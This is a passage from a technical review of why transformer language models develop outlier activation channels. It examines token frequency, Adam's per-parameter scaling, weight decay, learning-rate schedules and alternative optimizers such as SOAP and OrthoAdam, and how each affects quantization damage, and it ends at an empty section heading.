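Because the outliers hardly depend on context, Macocco and colleagues suspected that fixed parameters produce them. They decomposed the last matrix of the final feed-forward block into its singular vectors, the main directions in which it can push the hidden state. In Pythia, the second of these directions has 43 unusually large entries, and 25 of them fall on outlier channels, compared with less than one expected by chance. The final LayerNorm also contributes, with 20 of its 39 largest offsets on outlier channels.

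In Llama and OPT only the feed-forward matrix seems to matter, while in StableLM the LayerNorm weights stand out. The evidence for this is overlap, since the team didn't alter the parameters to see whether the outliers disappeared.

Pythia's public checkpoints show when the last-layer outliers develop:

| Training step | Tokens | Outlier channels | Of these, outliers at the end | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy, outliers zeroed |
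|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 billion | 1 | 0 | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| 2,000 | 4 billion | 7 | 3 | 26.4% | 26.5% |
| 3,000 | 6 billion | 22 | 7 | 29.6% | 29.4% |
| 5,000 | 10 billion | 42 | 12 | 32.4% | 30.7% |
| 16,000 | 34 billion | 22 | 9 | 37.6% | 34.3% |
| 64,000 | 134 billion | 21 | 18 | 41.1% | 35.7% |
| 143,000 | 300 billion | 36 | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% |

At step 500, Pythia already predicts words like "the", "and" and "of" too often. It has only one outlier channel at that point, and zeroing that channel makes no difference. The model therefore learns to favor frequent words before it has the outliers that seem to produce this preference later. Skewed token frequencies may encourage outliers, but a model can represent those frequencies without them.

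### Whether the two studies describe the same outliers

Both teams link outliers to token frequency, but Puccetti and colleagues correlate a channel's values with how common the input token is, while Macocco and colleagues focus on how common the predicted token is.

Without the outliers, BERT predicts common tokens more often, while most of the newer models predict them less often. Macocco and colleagues suggest that differences in the type of model and the definition of an outlier may explain this. The method of removal could also matter. Puccetti and colleagues disabled the channels in every layer, which disrupts BERT's use of context, and a model that can't use context may predict common words instead. Zeroing channels only in the last layer leaves the earlier processing intact and removes just the bonus they give to common tokens.

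The channels also differ. BERT's outliers have large parameters at the same position across layers, much like the outlier features that Dettmers and colleagues counted, whereas most last-layer outliers in the newer models are ordinary channels in earlier layers. In Pythia-12B, only 9 of the 22 last-layer outliers present at step 16,000 are still outliers at the end of training, but the three largest massive-activation channels in Pythia-410M were settled by about step 4,000. Macocco and colleagues found no massive activations in the last layer.

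The two studies probably describe different phenomena. The last-layer outliers, which are better understood, appear too late in the network to affect the attention and feed-forward inputs that Dettmers and colleagues measured, so they have little to do with the spread of outliers through the layers.

Token frequency also can't explain by itself why outliers vary with model size. All the Pythia models were trained on the same text, with the same skewed token frequencies, but extreme values are much larger in the bigger models.

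### Rare tokens and Adam

Skewed token counts might still contribute to outliers through the optimizer. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024), Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent, which uses one step size for all parameters. Gradient descent made almost no progress on rare tokens, while Adam improved on both common and rare tokens.

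Changing only how often each class appeared reproduced the gap with images. The two optimizers performed similarly when all classes were equally common, but gradient descent fell behind when class frequencies followed Zipf's law.

A simplified model shows why. Suppose each token $k$ has its own parameter $w_k$, which should reach zero, and the token's frequency $\pi_k$ weights its loss. With step size $\alpha$, gradient descent gives

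$$w_k^{(t)} = (1-\alpha\pi_k)^t\,w_k^{(0)}$$

For a common token with a frequency of 0.1, gradient descent with a step size of 10 removes the error in one step, and much larger steps would make training unstable. For a token with a frequency of 0.0001, the same step size removes 0.1% of the remaining error per step, so halving the error takes about 690 steps. Adam roughly divides each gradient by its usual size, which cancels the token frequency $\pi_k$, so the parameters for both tokens move at the same speed.

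Kunstner and colleagues' finding explains why Adam trains language models faster. It does not show that token frequency causes outliers, because they measured the loss and did not look for outlier channels.

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, come closer to a link. They show that under gradient descent the updates to all the token vectors add up to zero, at least for the part of the gradient that comes from the output layer. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to token $i$, and $\delta_{it}$ is 1 for the correct token $t$ and 0 for all others, the gradients sum to

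$$\sum_i -(\delta_{it}-p_i)\,\mathbf{h} = -\left(1-\sum_i p_i\right)\mathbf{h} = 0$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the final hidden state. Individual vectors move, but their average stays put. Adam breaks this balance because it scales up the updates for rare tokens. For a given gradient, a token that is 100 times rarer gets a step about ten times larger, and the average vector drifts away from zero.

When Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk gave all token vectors a shared scale, the drift nearly stopped. In a model with 125 million parameters, the length of the average vector fell from 82% of a typical vector's length to 3%. This is good evidence that skewed counts and Adam together produce a shared direction in the token vectors. But they didn't measure outliers in the hidden states, and a shared direction can be spread evenly over many channels rather than concentrated in a few.

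Skewed token frequencies are not enough to produce outliers. McClendon and colleagues cite a model with 1.4 billion parameters that lacks the usual outliers. Other researchers trained it on 1 trillion tokens with a different optimizer.

### The experiment that would settle the question

The clearest test would be to train the same model on ordinary text and on text with flattened token frequencies, using the same optimizer and several random seeds for each. If frequency drives outliers, they should be much smaller with flattened frequencies, in the middle layers as well as the last.

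It is difficult to flatten the counts without ruining the text, as the random replacements in BERT did. Researchers could preserve grammar and meaning by giving "the" 1,000 interchangeable codes and picking one at random each time the word occurs, with fewer codes for less common words. The model couldn't predict which code would be picked, but this would add a known amount to the loss, $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ for each "the", which researchers could subtract. They could also use the codes only in the input or only in the output, to test separately the two kinds of frequency that Puccetti et al. and Macocco et al. studied.

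As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test with measurements of outliers, although several experiments come close:

- *What do Large Language Models Learn beyond Language?* (2022) trained BERT and a related model on random sequences of 30,000 words, with either Zipf-like or equal frequencies. Equal frequencies led to lower accuracy on later tasks, by 9% for BERT and 2% for the other model.
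- *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) made a similar comparison in small language models, but varied only how often particular entities appeared and studied how well the models compared them.
- *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) put uniformly random tokens into training text. Randomizing the first two tokens of each passage moved the attention sink mostly to the second, and with more random tokens sinks tended to disappear. Like the BERT replacements, this makes the text less predictable as well as less skewed.

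Measuring activations in the models from the 2022 experiment would be an easy first step. But the experiment's texts have no word order, so attention is of little use in either version, and a lack of outliers there might not generalize to real language.

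## Experiments that change the training recipe at a fixed size

Training the same model from scratch several times, changing one setting each time, can reveal causes that comparisons of finished models can't. For example, OPT-175B and BLOOM-176B differ in too many ways for us to tell why only OPT loses much accuracy at 8 bits. If two models differ only in weight decay, any difference in their outliers must come from the weight decay or from chance. Repeating each run with several random seeds would help rule out chance, but few teams can afford that for large models.

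### Four settings at 6 billion parameters

Ahmadian and colleagues started with models of 410 million parameters, but these lost so little accuracy at 8 bits that the team moved up to 6 billion. They trained each version for up to 75,000 steps, or about 39 billion tokens, and varied four settings:

- Weight decay: at each step, the optimizer AdamW subtracts from every weight a small fraction of itself, equal to the learning rate times a coefficient λ. The team tried coefficients of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1.
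- Gradient clipping: when the overall length of the gradient exceeds 1, the training code scales it back down to 1. The team trained with and without this.
- Dropout: during training, the code sets a random share of each block's outputs to zero. The team tried shares of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8.
- Number format: fp16 or bf16.

They then quantized both weights and activations to 8 bits and averaged the percentage change in score over eight tests:

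| Weight decay | Clipping | Format | Dropout | Change at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | No | bf16 | 0 | −0.09% |
| 0.01 | No | bf16 | 0 | −0.26% |
| 0.001 | No | bf16 | 0 | −1.36% |
| 0.001 | Yes | bf16 | 0 | +0.41% |
| 0.01 | Yes | bf16 | 0 | +0.77% |
| 0.1 | Yes | bf16 | 0 | +0.32% |
| 0.1 | Yes | fp16 | 0 | −0.76% |
| 0.01 | Yes | fp16 | 0 | −1.73% |
| 0.1 | Yes | bf16 | 0.1 | +0.31% |
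| 0.1 | Yes | bf16 | 0.4 | −0.27% |
| 0.1 | Yes | bf16 | 0.8 | −0.57% |

Several models seem to improve after quantization, by up to 0.77%. Rounding should not make a model better, so these gains give a rough idea of how much the scores vary by chance. Only two losses are clearly larger than that: 1.36% with weak decay and no clipping, and 1.73% with fp16 and a decay of 0.01. About half of each loss comes from the word-prediction test LAMBADA, on which most of the other models gained slightly.

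The remaining differences are less certain. The fp16 model with a decay of 0.1 lost 0.76%, but nearly three quarters of that loss comes from three more wrong answers on a 100-question test. Ahmadian and colleagues conclude that more dropout makes quantization more harmful, but all four dropout results could be due to chance. The model with the most dropout was also much worse before quantization, averaging 51, compared with 64 to 66 for the others.

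The settings also interact, which makes it hard to say how much any one of them matters. Weak decay caused clear damage only without clipping, and fp16 caused clear damage only with the weaker decay.

The team attributes the fp16 result to numerical instability. Fp16 has 5 exponent bits, compared with 8 in bf16, and rounds any values smaller than about $3 \times 10^{-8}$ to zero during training. The team did not test this explanation directly. The fp16 runs also failed to converge until the team switched the LayerNorm arithmetic to 32 bits, so the format may not be the only difference.

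### The same recipe up to 52 billion parameters

Ahmadian and colleagues next chose the settings that seemed easiest to quantize (bf16, a weight decay of 0.1, gradient clipping and no dropout) and fully trained models of four sizes. Quantizing to 8 bits lowered the average score by about half a point in the two smallest models and by 0.24 points at 13 billion parameters, but raised it by 0.08 points at 52 billion. The paper's introduction instead gives a drop of about a quarter of a percent for the largest model.

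On three of the tests, the 52-billion-parameter model lost 0.01%, whereas OPT-66B lost about 42%. This is strong evidence that a model can be far larger than 6.7 billion parameters without failing at 8 bits. It is weaker evidence about which setting is responsible, because the team did not train a 52-billion-parameter model with a bad recipe for comparison.

### Why damage is an imperfect stand-in for outliers

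These experiments mainly measure lost accuracy, which is only indirect evidence about outliers. For example, the unclipped models with decays of 0.1 and 0.001 both had two outlier channels by the relative outlier rule, but one lost 15 times as much accuracy as the other. The two measures did agree for the fp16 model with a decay of 0.01, which lost the most accuracy and had the most outliers of any variant.

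Ahmadian and colleagues also measured the rounding error in the activations that enter the attention block. In the layer they use as an example, it was 6.9 times higher in fp16 than in bf16. This is closer to a measure of outliers, because each token has its own scale. If a token's largest value is $m$, the step between 8-bit values is $m/127$ and the typical rounding error is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{12}}\cdot\frac{m}{127} \approx \frac{m}{440}$$

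An error 6.9 times as high therefore suggests that the largest values were about seven times as large. But scaling up every activation by seven would raise the error just as much without making any channel stand out more. The fp16 activations did have a much wider spread overall, so scale may explain part of the difference.

The comparison with OPT is clearer. An OPT model of about the same size had 27.7 times the rounding error of the team's fully trained 6-billion-parameter model, but the standard deviation of its activations was only 1.8 times as high. Relative to the spread of its activations, OPT's error was about 15 times as high, as a few very large values would produce.

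Measures of outliers can fail to predict the damage from quantization. *Beyond Outliers* (Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2025) compared models that had the same loss but were trained with different optimizers. At 760 million parameters, neither the max-to-median ratio nor kurtosis predicted how accurate a model would be after 4-bit quantization of its weights and activations. However, the study measured outliers in the output of the last block, and damage also depends on how errors build up across the network. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar build-up and finds that damage at the same number of bits varies widely with model size, quantization method and task.

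### Measuring the largest activation directly

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* includes training runs that avoid this problem. Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a Llama-style design on 100 billion tokens, changed one setting at a time, and recorded the largest activation:

| Change from the standard recipe | Perplexity | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 3,818 |
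| No weight decay (normally 0.1) | 10.4 | 12,275 |
| No learning-rate decay | 10.7 | 2,870 |
| 200 billion training tokens | 9.5 | 1,848 |
| Training loss only from position 1,024 onward | 10.1 | 38,470 |

Removing weight decay more than tripled the largest activation. This supports the finding that weak decay is harmful and is consistent with the very large activations that Fahradyan and colleagues found in a tiny GPT trained without decay.

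The biggest change came from excluding the predictions at the first 1,023 positions of each passage from the training loss. The largest activation grew tenfold, while perplexity stayed at 10.1. Attention sinks became much less common, so larger activations do not always come with more sinks.

Training on twice as much text halved the largest activation and improved perplexity. Dettmers and colleagues found the opposite trend across finished models, with better perplexity accompanying more outlier channels and, at the largest sizes, bigger outliers. The two studies measured different things, but the doubled-text result shows that a better model need not have larger extreme values.

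These are single runs, and the table gives absolute sizes, which would also rise if all the activations grew together. Experiments on a much smaller model suggest that this overall growth explains at least part of the change.

### Turning weight decay off partway through training

McClendon and colleagues continued training their 51-million-parameter model from a checkpoint near the peak of its largest activation, once with weight decay and once without. Both runs used the same batches of text in the same order and kept the optimizer's gradient history, so the decay coefficient was the only difference. Each run lasted 8,000 steps, with measurements every 100 steps.

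Without weight decay, the median activation kept rising. With a decay of 0.1, it fell by 11% even at a constant learning rate, and by 18% when the learning rate followed its normal downward schedule. Weight decay therefore caused the general decline in activation size, and the schedule made the decline larger. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) found a similar pattern in a bigger model with 1.2 billion parameters, where the attention weights grew as the learning rate warmed up and shrank as it fell.

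Weight decay's effect on the outlier is less clear. With decay and a constant learning rate, the largest activation was noisy and levelled off instead of falling. The experiment therefore shows that weight decay controls the overall scale of the activations, but not that it controls how large the outlier is relative to the rest.

The team also tried decay coefficients $\lambda$ of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. With stronger decay, the largest activation peaked earlier and lower. The peak's height was roughly proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$, so four times as much decay cut it by about half. With no decay, the largest activation did not peak during the run.

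### The balance between growth and decay

To explain the peak, McClendon and colleagues consider the weights that write into the outlier's channel, which are rows of the output matrices in the attention and feed-forward blocks. Call all of these weights together $\mathbf{w}$, and suppose that the outlier's size $m$ is proportional to their length $\|\mathbf{w}\|$. At each step, AdamW makes the update

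$$\mathbf{w}_{t+1} = \mathbf{w}_t - \eta\,(\tilde{\mathbf{g}}_t + \lambda\mathbf{w}_t)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\tilde{\mathbf{g}}_t$ is the gradient after Adam's scaling. The first term in the brackets can lengthen the weights, and the second always shortens them. Squaring the length and dropping the terms in $\eta^2$ gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\|\mathbf{w}\|^2 \approx 2\eta\,\|\mathbf{w}\|^2\,(\tilde{G} - \lambda), \qquad \tilde{G} = -\frac{\langle\mathbf{w},\tilde{\mathbf{g}}\rangle}{\|\mathbf{w}\|^2}$$

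Here $\tilde{G}$ is the growth that the gradient produces, relative to the current length of the weights. The weights grow while $\tilde{G} > \lambda$ and stop growing when the two are equal.

How high the peak is depends on how quickly $\tilde{G}$ falls as the outlier grows. The team assumes that the part of the gradient that lengthens the weights, $\|\mathbf{w}\|\tilde{G}$, is proportional to some power $m^q$. Since $\|\mathbf{w}\|$ is proportional to $m$, $\tilde{G}$ is then proportional to $m^{q-1}$. Setting this equal to $\lambda$ gives

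$$m_{\text{peak}} \propto \lambda^{-1/(1-q)}$$

The measured exponent of about −1/2 requires $q = -1$, which makes $\tilde{G}$ proportional to $1/m^2$. For example, if $\tilde{G}$ is 0.4 when the outlier is 20, $\tilde{G}$ falls to 0.1 when the outlier reaches 40. The outlier would therefore peak at 20 in a model with a decay of 0.4 and at 40 in one with a decay of 0.1.

This account depends on Adam's scaling. In Pythia-410M, the raw gradients would give the large channels a growth rate of only about 0.0001, far below the decay coefficient of 0.01. Adam's scaling greatly amplifies gradients that are small but consistently point the same way. After a similar rescaling, the growth rate was above 0.01 for the group of large channels and near zero for random channels. The team estimated these rates from fresh text because they did not have the optimizer's records.

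The model does not predict the exponent of −1/2, because the team used that measurement to choose $q$. They also measured the exponent using only four decay coefficients in one small model.

Ordinary weights can follow the same rule for a different reason. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) and *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (2025) both describe how AdamW brings the size of a whole weight matrix to a level proportional to $\sqrt{\eta/\lambda}$. Even updates in random directions lengthen a weight vector, much as a random walk drifts away from its starting point. They add about $\eta^2\|\tilde{\mathbf{g}}\|^2$ to its squared length per step, while decay removes about $2\eta\lambda\|\mathbf{w}\|^2$. When these are equal,

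$$\|\mathbf{w}\|^2 \approx \frac{\eta\,\|\tilde{\mathbf{g}}\|^2}{2\lambda}$$

The length is again proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$, even though no force specifically favours outliers. The growth comes from one of the $\eta^2$ terms that McClendon and colleagues drop, so random updates may account for part of their result. Varying the learning rate could help separate the two explanations, because only the second formula for the balance point includes it.

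The model also doesn't explain why the outlier declines after its peak. With a decay of 0.1, the weights that write into the channel grew from 10.8 to 11.5 while the outlier was shrinking. The activation per unit of weight fell from 4.2 to 3.2, which more than offset the growth. McClendon and colleagues say they don't know why this ratio fell. The continued growth means the weights had not quite reached the balance point when the activation peaked.

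### Learning-rate schedules and training length

Two studies argued that longer training makes models harder to quantize. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) found that quantization does more damage to models trained on more text, so beyond some point additional text makes the quantized model worse. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reached a similar conclusion from checkpoints of existing models.

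Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, argue that the effect these studies attributed to training length was due to the learning rate. They looked at SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model whose developers kept the learning rate constant for most of an 11-trillion-token run and then lowered it. The damage from 4-bit quantization rose early, stayed fairly flat for trillions of tokens, and increased sharply once the learning rate began to fall.

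To test this, the team trained a 160-million-parameter model at a constant learning rate and lowered the rate at different points, producing finished models trained on about 10 to 100 billion tokens. Damage jumped each time the learning rate fell, and the finished models all had similar damage. With the more common cosine schedule, which lowers the rate gradually throughout training, damage varied with training length, but changing the peak learning rate had a larger effect.

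The same study offers some support for the earlier result on weight decay. Among models with similar loss, those trained with stronger decay degraded less at 3 and 4 bits, although the learning rate mattered more. As an alternative to lowering the learning rate, the team averaged the weights of several recent checkpoints from the constant-rate run. At 3 bits, the averaged model had a lower loss than any of the models with a lowered rate.

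These results provide little evidence about outlier features, because the main experiments quantize only the weights and leave the activations at full precision. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues suggest that as the learning rate falls, small changes to the model's weights raise the loss more. Their measurements of the loss around each model fit this but do not prove that it is the cause.

Outliers in the weights don't seem to explain the damage either. Armstrong (2026), in *When Flat Minima Fail*, quantized the weights of all 154 checkpoints of Pythia-160M:

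| Training step | Learning rate, share of peak | Perplexity | Increase at 8 bits | Increase at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99% | 40.1 | 0.04% | 6.8% |
| 70,000 | 57% | 33.7 | 0.11% | 11.4% |
| 100,000 | 29% | 34.0 | 0.20% | 47.0% |
| 143,000 | 10% | 35.3 | 0.79% | 517.1% |

The excess kurtosis of the weights (kurtosis minus 3) peaked at 27.9 around step 87,000 and then fell to 3.3. The damage from 4-bit quantization grew most while outliers in the weights were shrinking.

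Armstrong attributes the increase in 4-bit damage to continued training after perplexity stopped improving at step 77,000, not to the falling learning rate. A single run can't separate these explanations, since the learning rate was falling the whole time. Armstrong also continued training from step 70,000 with several schedules, but used batches of about 8,000 tokens instead of the original run's 2 million. With the original schedule, perplexity rose to 44.0 by step 100,000 and the 4-bit damage reached only 12.3%, so the experiment did not reproduce the increase. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues ended runs at different points, which gives better evidence, and their results favour the learning rate explanation.

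## Experiments that change the optimizer

Weight decay and the learning rate affect how large outliers become, but they don't explain why the large values collect in single channels. The transformer's design doesn't obviously explain this either. Adam might, because it scales each parameter's update separately. Several teams have tested this by training the same model with different optimizers.

### Why no channel should be special

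Take a finished model and rotate its hidden state, so that each vector $\mathbf{h}$ becomes $\mathbf{R}\mathbf{h}$ for some rotation matrix $\mathbf{R}$. To do this, multiply every matrix that writes to the hidden state by $\mathbf{R}$, and correct every matrix $\mathbf{W}$ that reads from it:

$$(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{R}^\top)(\mathbf{R}\mathbf{h}) = \mathbf{W}\mathbf{h}$$

Each block then receives the same input as before, so the model makes the same predictions, although every channel now holds different numbers. RMSNorm doesn't interfere, because a rotation leaves a vector's length unchanged. (Its learned weights $\gamma_j$ do act on single channels, but one can first multiply them into the next matrix.)

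Good predictions don't require any particular set of channels. If a model stored its features along random directions, a large feature would spread over all $d$ channels, with about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length in each. A feature of length 60 would add only about 0.94 to each of 4,096 channels, so none would be an outlier. Elhage and colleagues concluded that something in the model or its training must favour the coordinate axes.

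Gradient descent does not favour them. If one rotates the parameters by a matrix $\mathbf{Q}$, the gradient $\mathbf{g}$ becomes $\mathbf{Q}\mathbf{g}$. Taking a step of size $\eta$ and rotating back gives the original step:

$$\mathbf{Q}^\top(\eta\,\mathbf{Q}\mathbf{g}) = \eta\,\mathbf{g}$$

Adam divides each coordinate of the gradient by that coordinate's usual size, so its first step moves every parameter with a nonzero gradient by about the learning rate, $\eta$. Suppose a model has two parameters, the gradient is (4, 3) and $\eta$ is 0.1. Adam's first step then moves both parameters by about 0.1. Rotating the coordinates can turn this gradient into (5, 0), in which case Adam's first step moves only the first coordinate, again by about 0.1.

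| | Step in the original coordinates | Step in rotated coordinates, after rotating back |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | −(0.4, 0.3) | −(0.4, 0.3) |
| Adam | −(0.1, 0.1) | −(0.08, 0.06) |

Adam updates the same model in a different direction depending on the coordinates used for its parameters. The example shows that the choice of axes can affect training under Adam, but it doesn't show that Adam makes one channel grow far larger than the others.

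### Ruling out other causes

Elhage and colleagues identified Adam as the source of the outlier features by ruling out other candidates in their 200-million-parameter model. They first tested LayerNorm, which has a separate learned weight for each channel, by replacing it with a version that has one weight for the whole vector and doesn't subtract the mean. The new model performed just as well, and its kurtosis was similar or higher, so LayerNorm was not the source.

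Other researchers had suggested that the cause was limited numerical precision. Computers lose digits when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a model might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate channels. To test this, the team applied a random rotation to the trained model. The loss was about 3.02 before the rotation and changed by much less than it normally varies between random seeds.

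Precision might still matter during training, so the team also trained models with built-in rotations. In the shared-rotation model, every block used the same fixed random rotation to read from the hidden state and its inverse to write back. In the independent-rotation model, each read and write used its own rotation. Both models learned just as well as the ordinary one, and their hidden states had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3, the value for random directions.

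The shared-rotation model still had outliers. When the team measured the same vectors after the rotation, in the coordinates that the blocks' weights use, the kurtosis was about as high as in the ordinary model. In the independent-rotation model, whose layers had no coordinates in common, the kurtosis was only slightly raised, mostly in the early layers. Outliers thus follow the axes of the weights and become large only when many layers share those axes. This fits Dettmers's observation that the layers of large models use the same outlier channels. But models without common axes learned equally well, which suggests that the agreement between layers is a side effect.

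Adam was the strongest remaining operation that depends on the axes of the weights. The team blamed it only provisionally, because all the models in the study could have shared another, unidentified cause. They did not train a model without Adam.

### Training with plain gradient descent

Two other researchers ran that comparison in 2024 by training a 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, which averages recent gradients but doesn't rescale each parameter's update separately. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with SGD, even though the models reached the same loss.

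This is direct evidence that Adam caused the outliers in that model. However, the published curves come from one middle layer and the last token of one short sentence, so they couldn't show extreme values at the first token. SGD also needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, which makes the experiment impractical to repeat on a large language model.

*From Attention to Activation* includes a larger comparison, on a GPT-2 with 130 million parameters. All the models have two important changes to the usual design: a modified softmax and a normalization layer with only one learned weight. The team trained the SGD models eight times as long as the others.

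| Optimizer | Perplexity | Kurtosis | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 26.6 | 140.0 | 432.0 |
| RMSProp | 27.4 | 70.5 | 302.2 |
| SGD with momentum | 25.3 | 5.0 | 17.8 |
| SGD without momentum | 33.4 | 3.2 | 13.1 |
| OrthoAdam | 26.8 | 3.0 | 43.5 |

RMSProp rescales each parameter's gradient as Adam does, but has no momentum. It still produced outliers, so rescaling seems to be the important part. SGD with momentum had the lowest perplexity in the table, so its low kurtosis was not the result of poor training.

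He and colleagues avoided the difference in training length by switching to a simpler image classifier that Adam and SGD train at similar speeds. SGD again produced smaller outliers. This makes it less likely that SGD's extra steps explain the smaller outliers in the language models, although the image classifier isn't a transformer.

### Making Adam less adaptive

It is also possible to weaken Adam's rescaling without replacing it. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and a running average $v$ of its square. It then updates the parameter by

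$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

The constant $\epsilon$ in Adam's denominator prevents division by zero and is usually $10^{-8}$. Raising it to $10^{-5}$ hardly affects a parameter whose gradients are typically around $10^{-3}$. But if the gradients are around $10^{-7}$, the denominator becomes about 92 times as large and the parameter almost stops moving. A larger $\epsilon$ therefore mostly removes the boost Adam gives to parameters with tiny gradients.

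He and colleagues found that a larger $\epsilon$ and a lower learning rate each reduced outliers. In a small model, lowering the peak learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0003 reduced them without slowing learning. Vlassis and colleagues later found that higher learning rates raised the max-to-median ratio with every optimizer they tested, so differences between optimizers can partly come from the learning rate chosen for each.

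The result most relevant to size comes from models with 7 billion parameters, slightly above the supposed threshold. With the usual $\epsilon$, average kurtosis rose above 600 within 6 billion tokens of training. With $\epsilon$ at $10^{-5}$, it peaked below 10. The second model learned much more slowly, and the run was short. But the two models were the same size, so reaching 7 billion parameters does not by itself produce extreme outliers.

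### Learned rotations: Shampoo and SOAP

Some optimizers choose their own coordinates. For a weight matrix with gradient $\mathbf{G}$, Shampoo keeps running totals of $\mathbf{G}\mathbf{G}^\top$ and $\mathbf{G}^\top\mathbf{G}$, which record how the gradients of different rows and columns vary together. SOAP, a later method, takes the eigenvectors of these matrices, $\mathbf{Q}_L$ and $\mathbf{Q}_R$, and uses them to rotate the gradient:

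$$\mathbf{G}' = \mathbf{Q}_L^\top\,\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{Q}_R$$

It applies AdamW to $\mathbf{G}'$ and rotates the resulting step back. Shampoo is closely related to the same procedure with AdaFactor, a variant of Adam that uses less memory, in place of AdamW. Both methods still rescale each coordinate separately, but the coordinates no longer correspond to single channels.

To separate the effect of rescaling from that of the choice of axes, He and colleagues trained 130-million-parameter models with AdamW and AdaFactor, each in ordinary and rotated coordinates. Rotation greatly reduced the outliers with both optimizers.

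They then trained 125-million-parameter models with Meta's OPT design and quantized the weights and activations to 8 bits. Each AdamW row below keeps the changes from the rows above it. The last row uses SOAP instead of AdamW, with $\epsilon$ back at its usual value.

| Training settings | Kurtosis | Perplexity | Perplexity at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, default settings | 25.6 | 16.00 | 63.4 ± 50.1 |
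| No dropout | 46.7 | 15.53 | 105.9 ± 25.0 |
| Higher learning rate | 61.4 | 15.40 | 59.0 ± 10.7 |
| Larger $\epsilon$ | 43.6 | 15.19 | 216.2 ± 87.5 |
| SOAP instead of AdamW | 5.1 | 14.80 | 16.43 ± 0.12 |

SOAP is the only optimizer in the table whose model survives quantization, and it also has the best perplexity beforehand. It achieves this with ordinary LayerNorm and ordinary attention, so here the improvement comes from the optimizer alone. (Removing the normalization layers reduced outliers even with AdamW.)

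Among the AdamW models, lower kurtosis did not mean less damage from quantization. The model with the highest kurtosis, 61.4, was damaged least, and one with a kurtosis of 43.6 was damaged most. The ± figures measure variation from quantizing the same model repeatedly with different calibration text, not variation between training runs.

The effect of SOAP also depended on the architecture. In a model with a gate that can switch off an attention head's output, changing from AdamW to SOAP lowered kurtosis only from 28.8 to 16.7. A larger $\epsilon$ lowered it slightly more, to 16.0.

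### Random rotations: OrthoAdam

*From Attention to Activation* introduces OrthoAdam, an optimizer that gives each parameter tensor a fixed random rotation. It rotates the gradient, calculates Adam's running averages and step in the new coordinates, and rotates the step back. Because each tensor has its own rotation, Adam no longer favours the same axes across layers. This resembles the independent-rotation model of Elhage and colleagues, but OrthoAdam applies its rotations only during training and leaves the model's design unchanged.

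The team often combined OrthoAdam with a new attention function, softmax-1, which adds 1 to the denominator of the usual softmax:

$$\text{softmax-1}(x_i) = \frac{e^{x_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

Ordinary attention probabilities must add up to 1, so a head must assign probability to some tokens, often the first, even when none are useful. With softmax-1, all the probabilities can be close to 0.

In models with 130 million parameters, the team tested the two changes separately and recorded kurtosis for the first token and for all the others:

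| Change | GPT-2, first token | GPT-2, other tokens | Llama 2 design, first token | Llama 2 design, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 514.9 | 141.5 | 435.0 | 170.0 |
| Softmax-1 only | 175.4 | 144.2 | 208.2 | 181.2 |
| OrthoAdam only | 446.4 | 20.2 | 435.8 | 169.5 |
| Both | 10.1 | 7.3 | 4.2 | 6.9 |

The team argues that first-token attention and outlier activations are unrelated problems with separate solutions. The GPT-2 results partly support this, because OrthoAdam alone removes most of the outliers at ordinary tokens. But in the Llama 2 design, OrthoAdam has essentially no effect unless softmax-1 is also used, so whatever makes attention concentrate on the first token can apparently sustain outliers at other tokens too.

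Normalization makes as much difference. The next comparison uses shorter training runs of the 130-million-parameter GPT-2, all with softmax-1:

| Normalization | Kurtosis with Adam | Kurtosis with OrthoAdam |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | 244.7 | 188.4 |
| RMSNorm, one weight per channel | 230.4 | 380.9 |
| RMSNorm, one weight in total | 140.0 | 3.0 |

OrthoAdam removes almost all of the excess kurtosis when the normalization layer has a single weight, but it barely helps or makes kurtosis worse when the layer has separate weights for each channel. Neither the optimizer nor the single weight is enough by itself, which agrees with Elhage and colleagues' finding that a single weight leaves outliers in place under Adam.

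It's unclear why SOAP succeeded with ordinary LayerNorm when OrthoAdam did not. SOAP's learned rotation might work better than OrthoAdam's random one, but the experiments also used different text, batch sizes and formulas for kurtosis, and nobody repeated the training runs with several seeds.

At larger sizes, the team tested only the full combination of OrthoAdam and softmax-1. With Adam and ordinary softmax, kurtosis at tokens after the first rose from 77.9 at 60 million parameters to 351.9 at 1.4 billion, although wider models can have higher kurtosis without larger outliers. With OrthoAdam and softmax-1, kurtosis fell from 7.0 to 3.0 over the same range. Coarse 8-bit quantization raised the standard 1.4-billion-parameter model's perplexity from 13.44 to 45.05, but raised the modified model's only from 13.33 to 13.45.

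### Muon and the embedding layer

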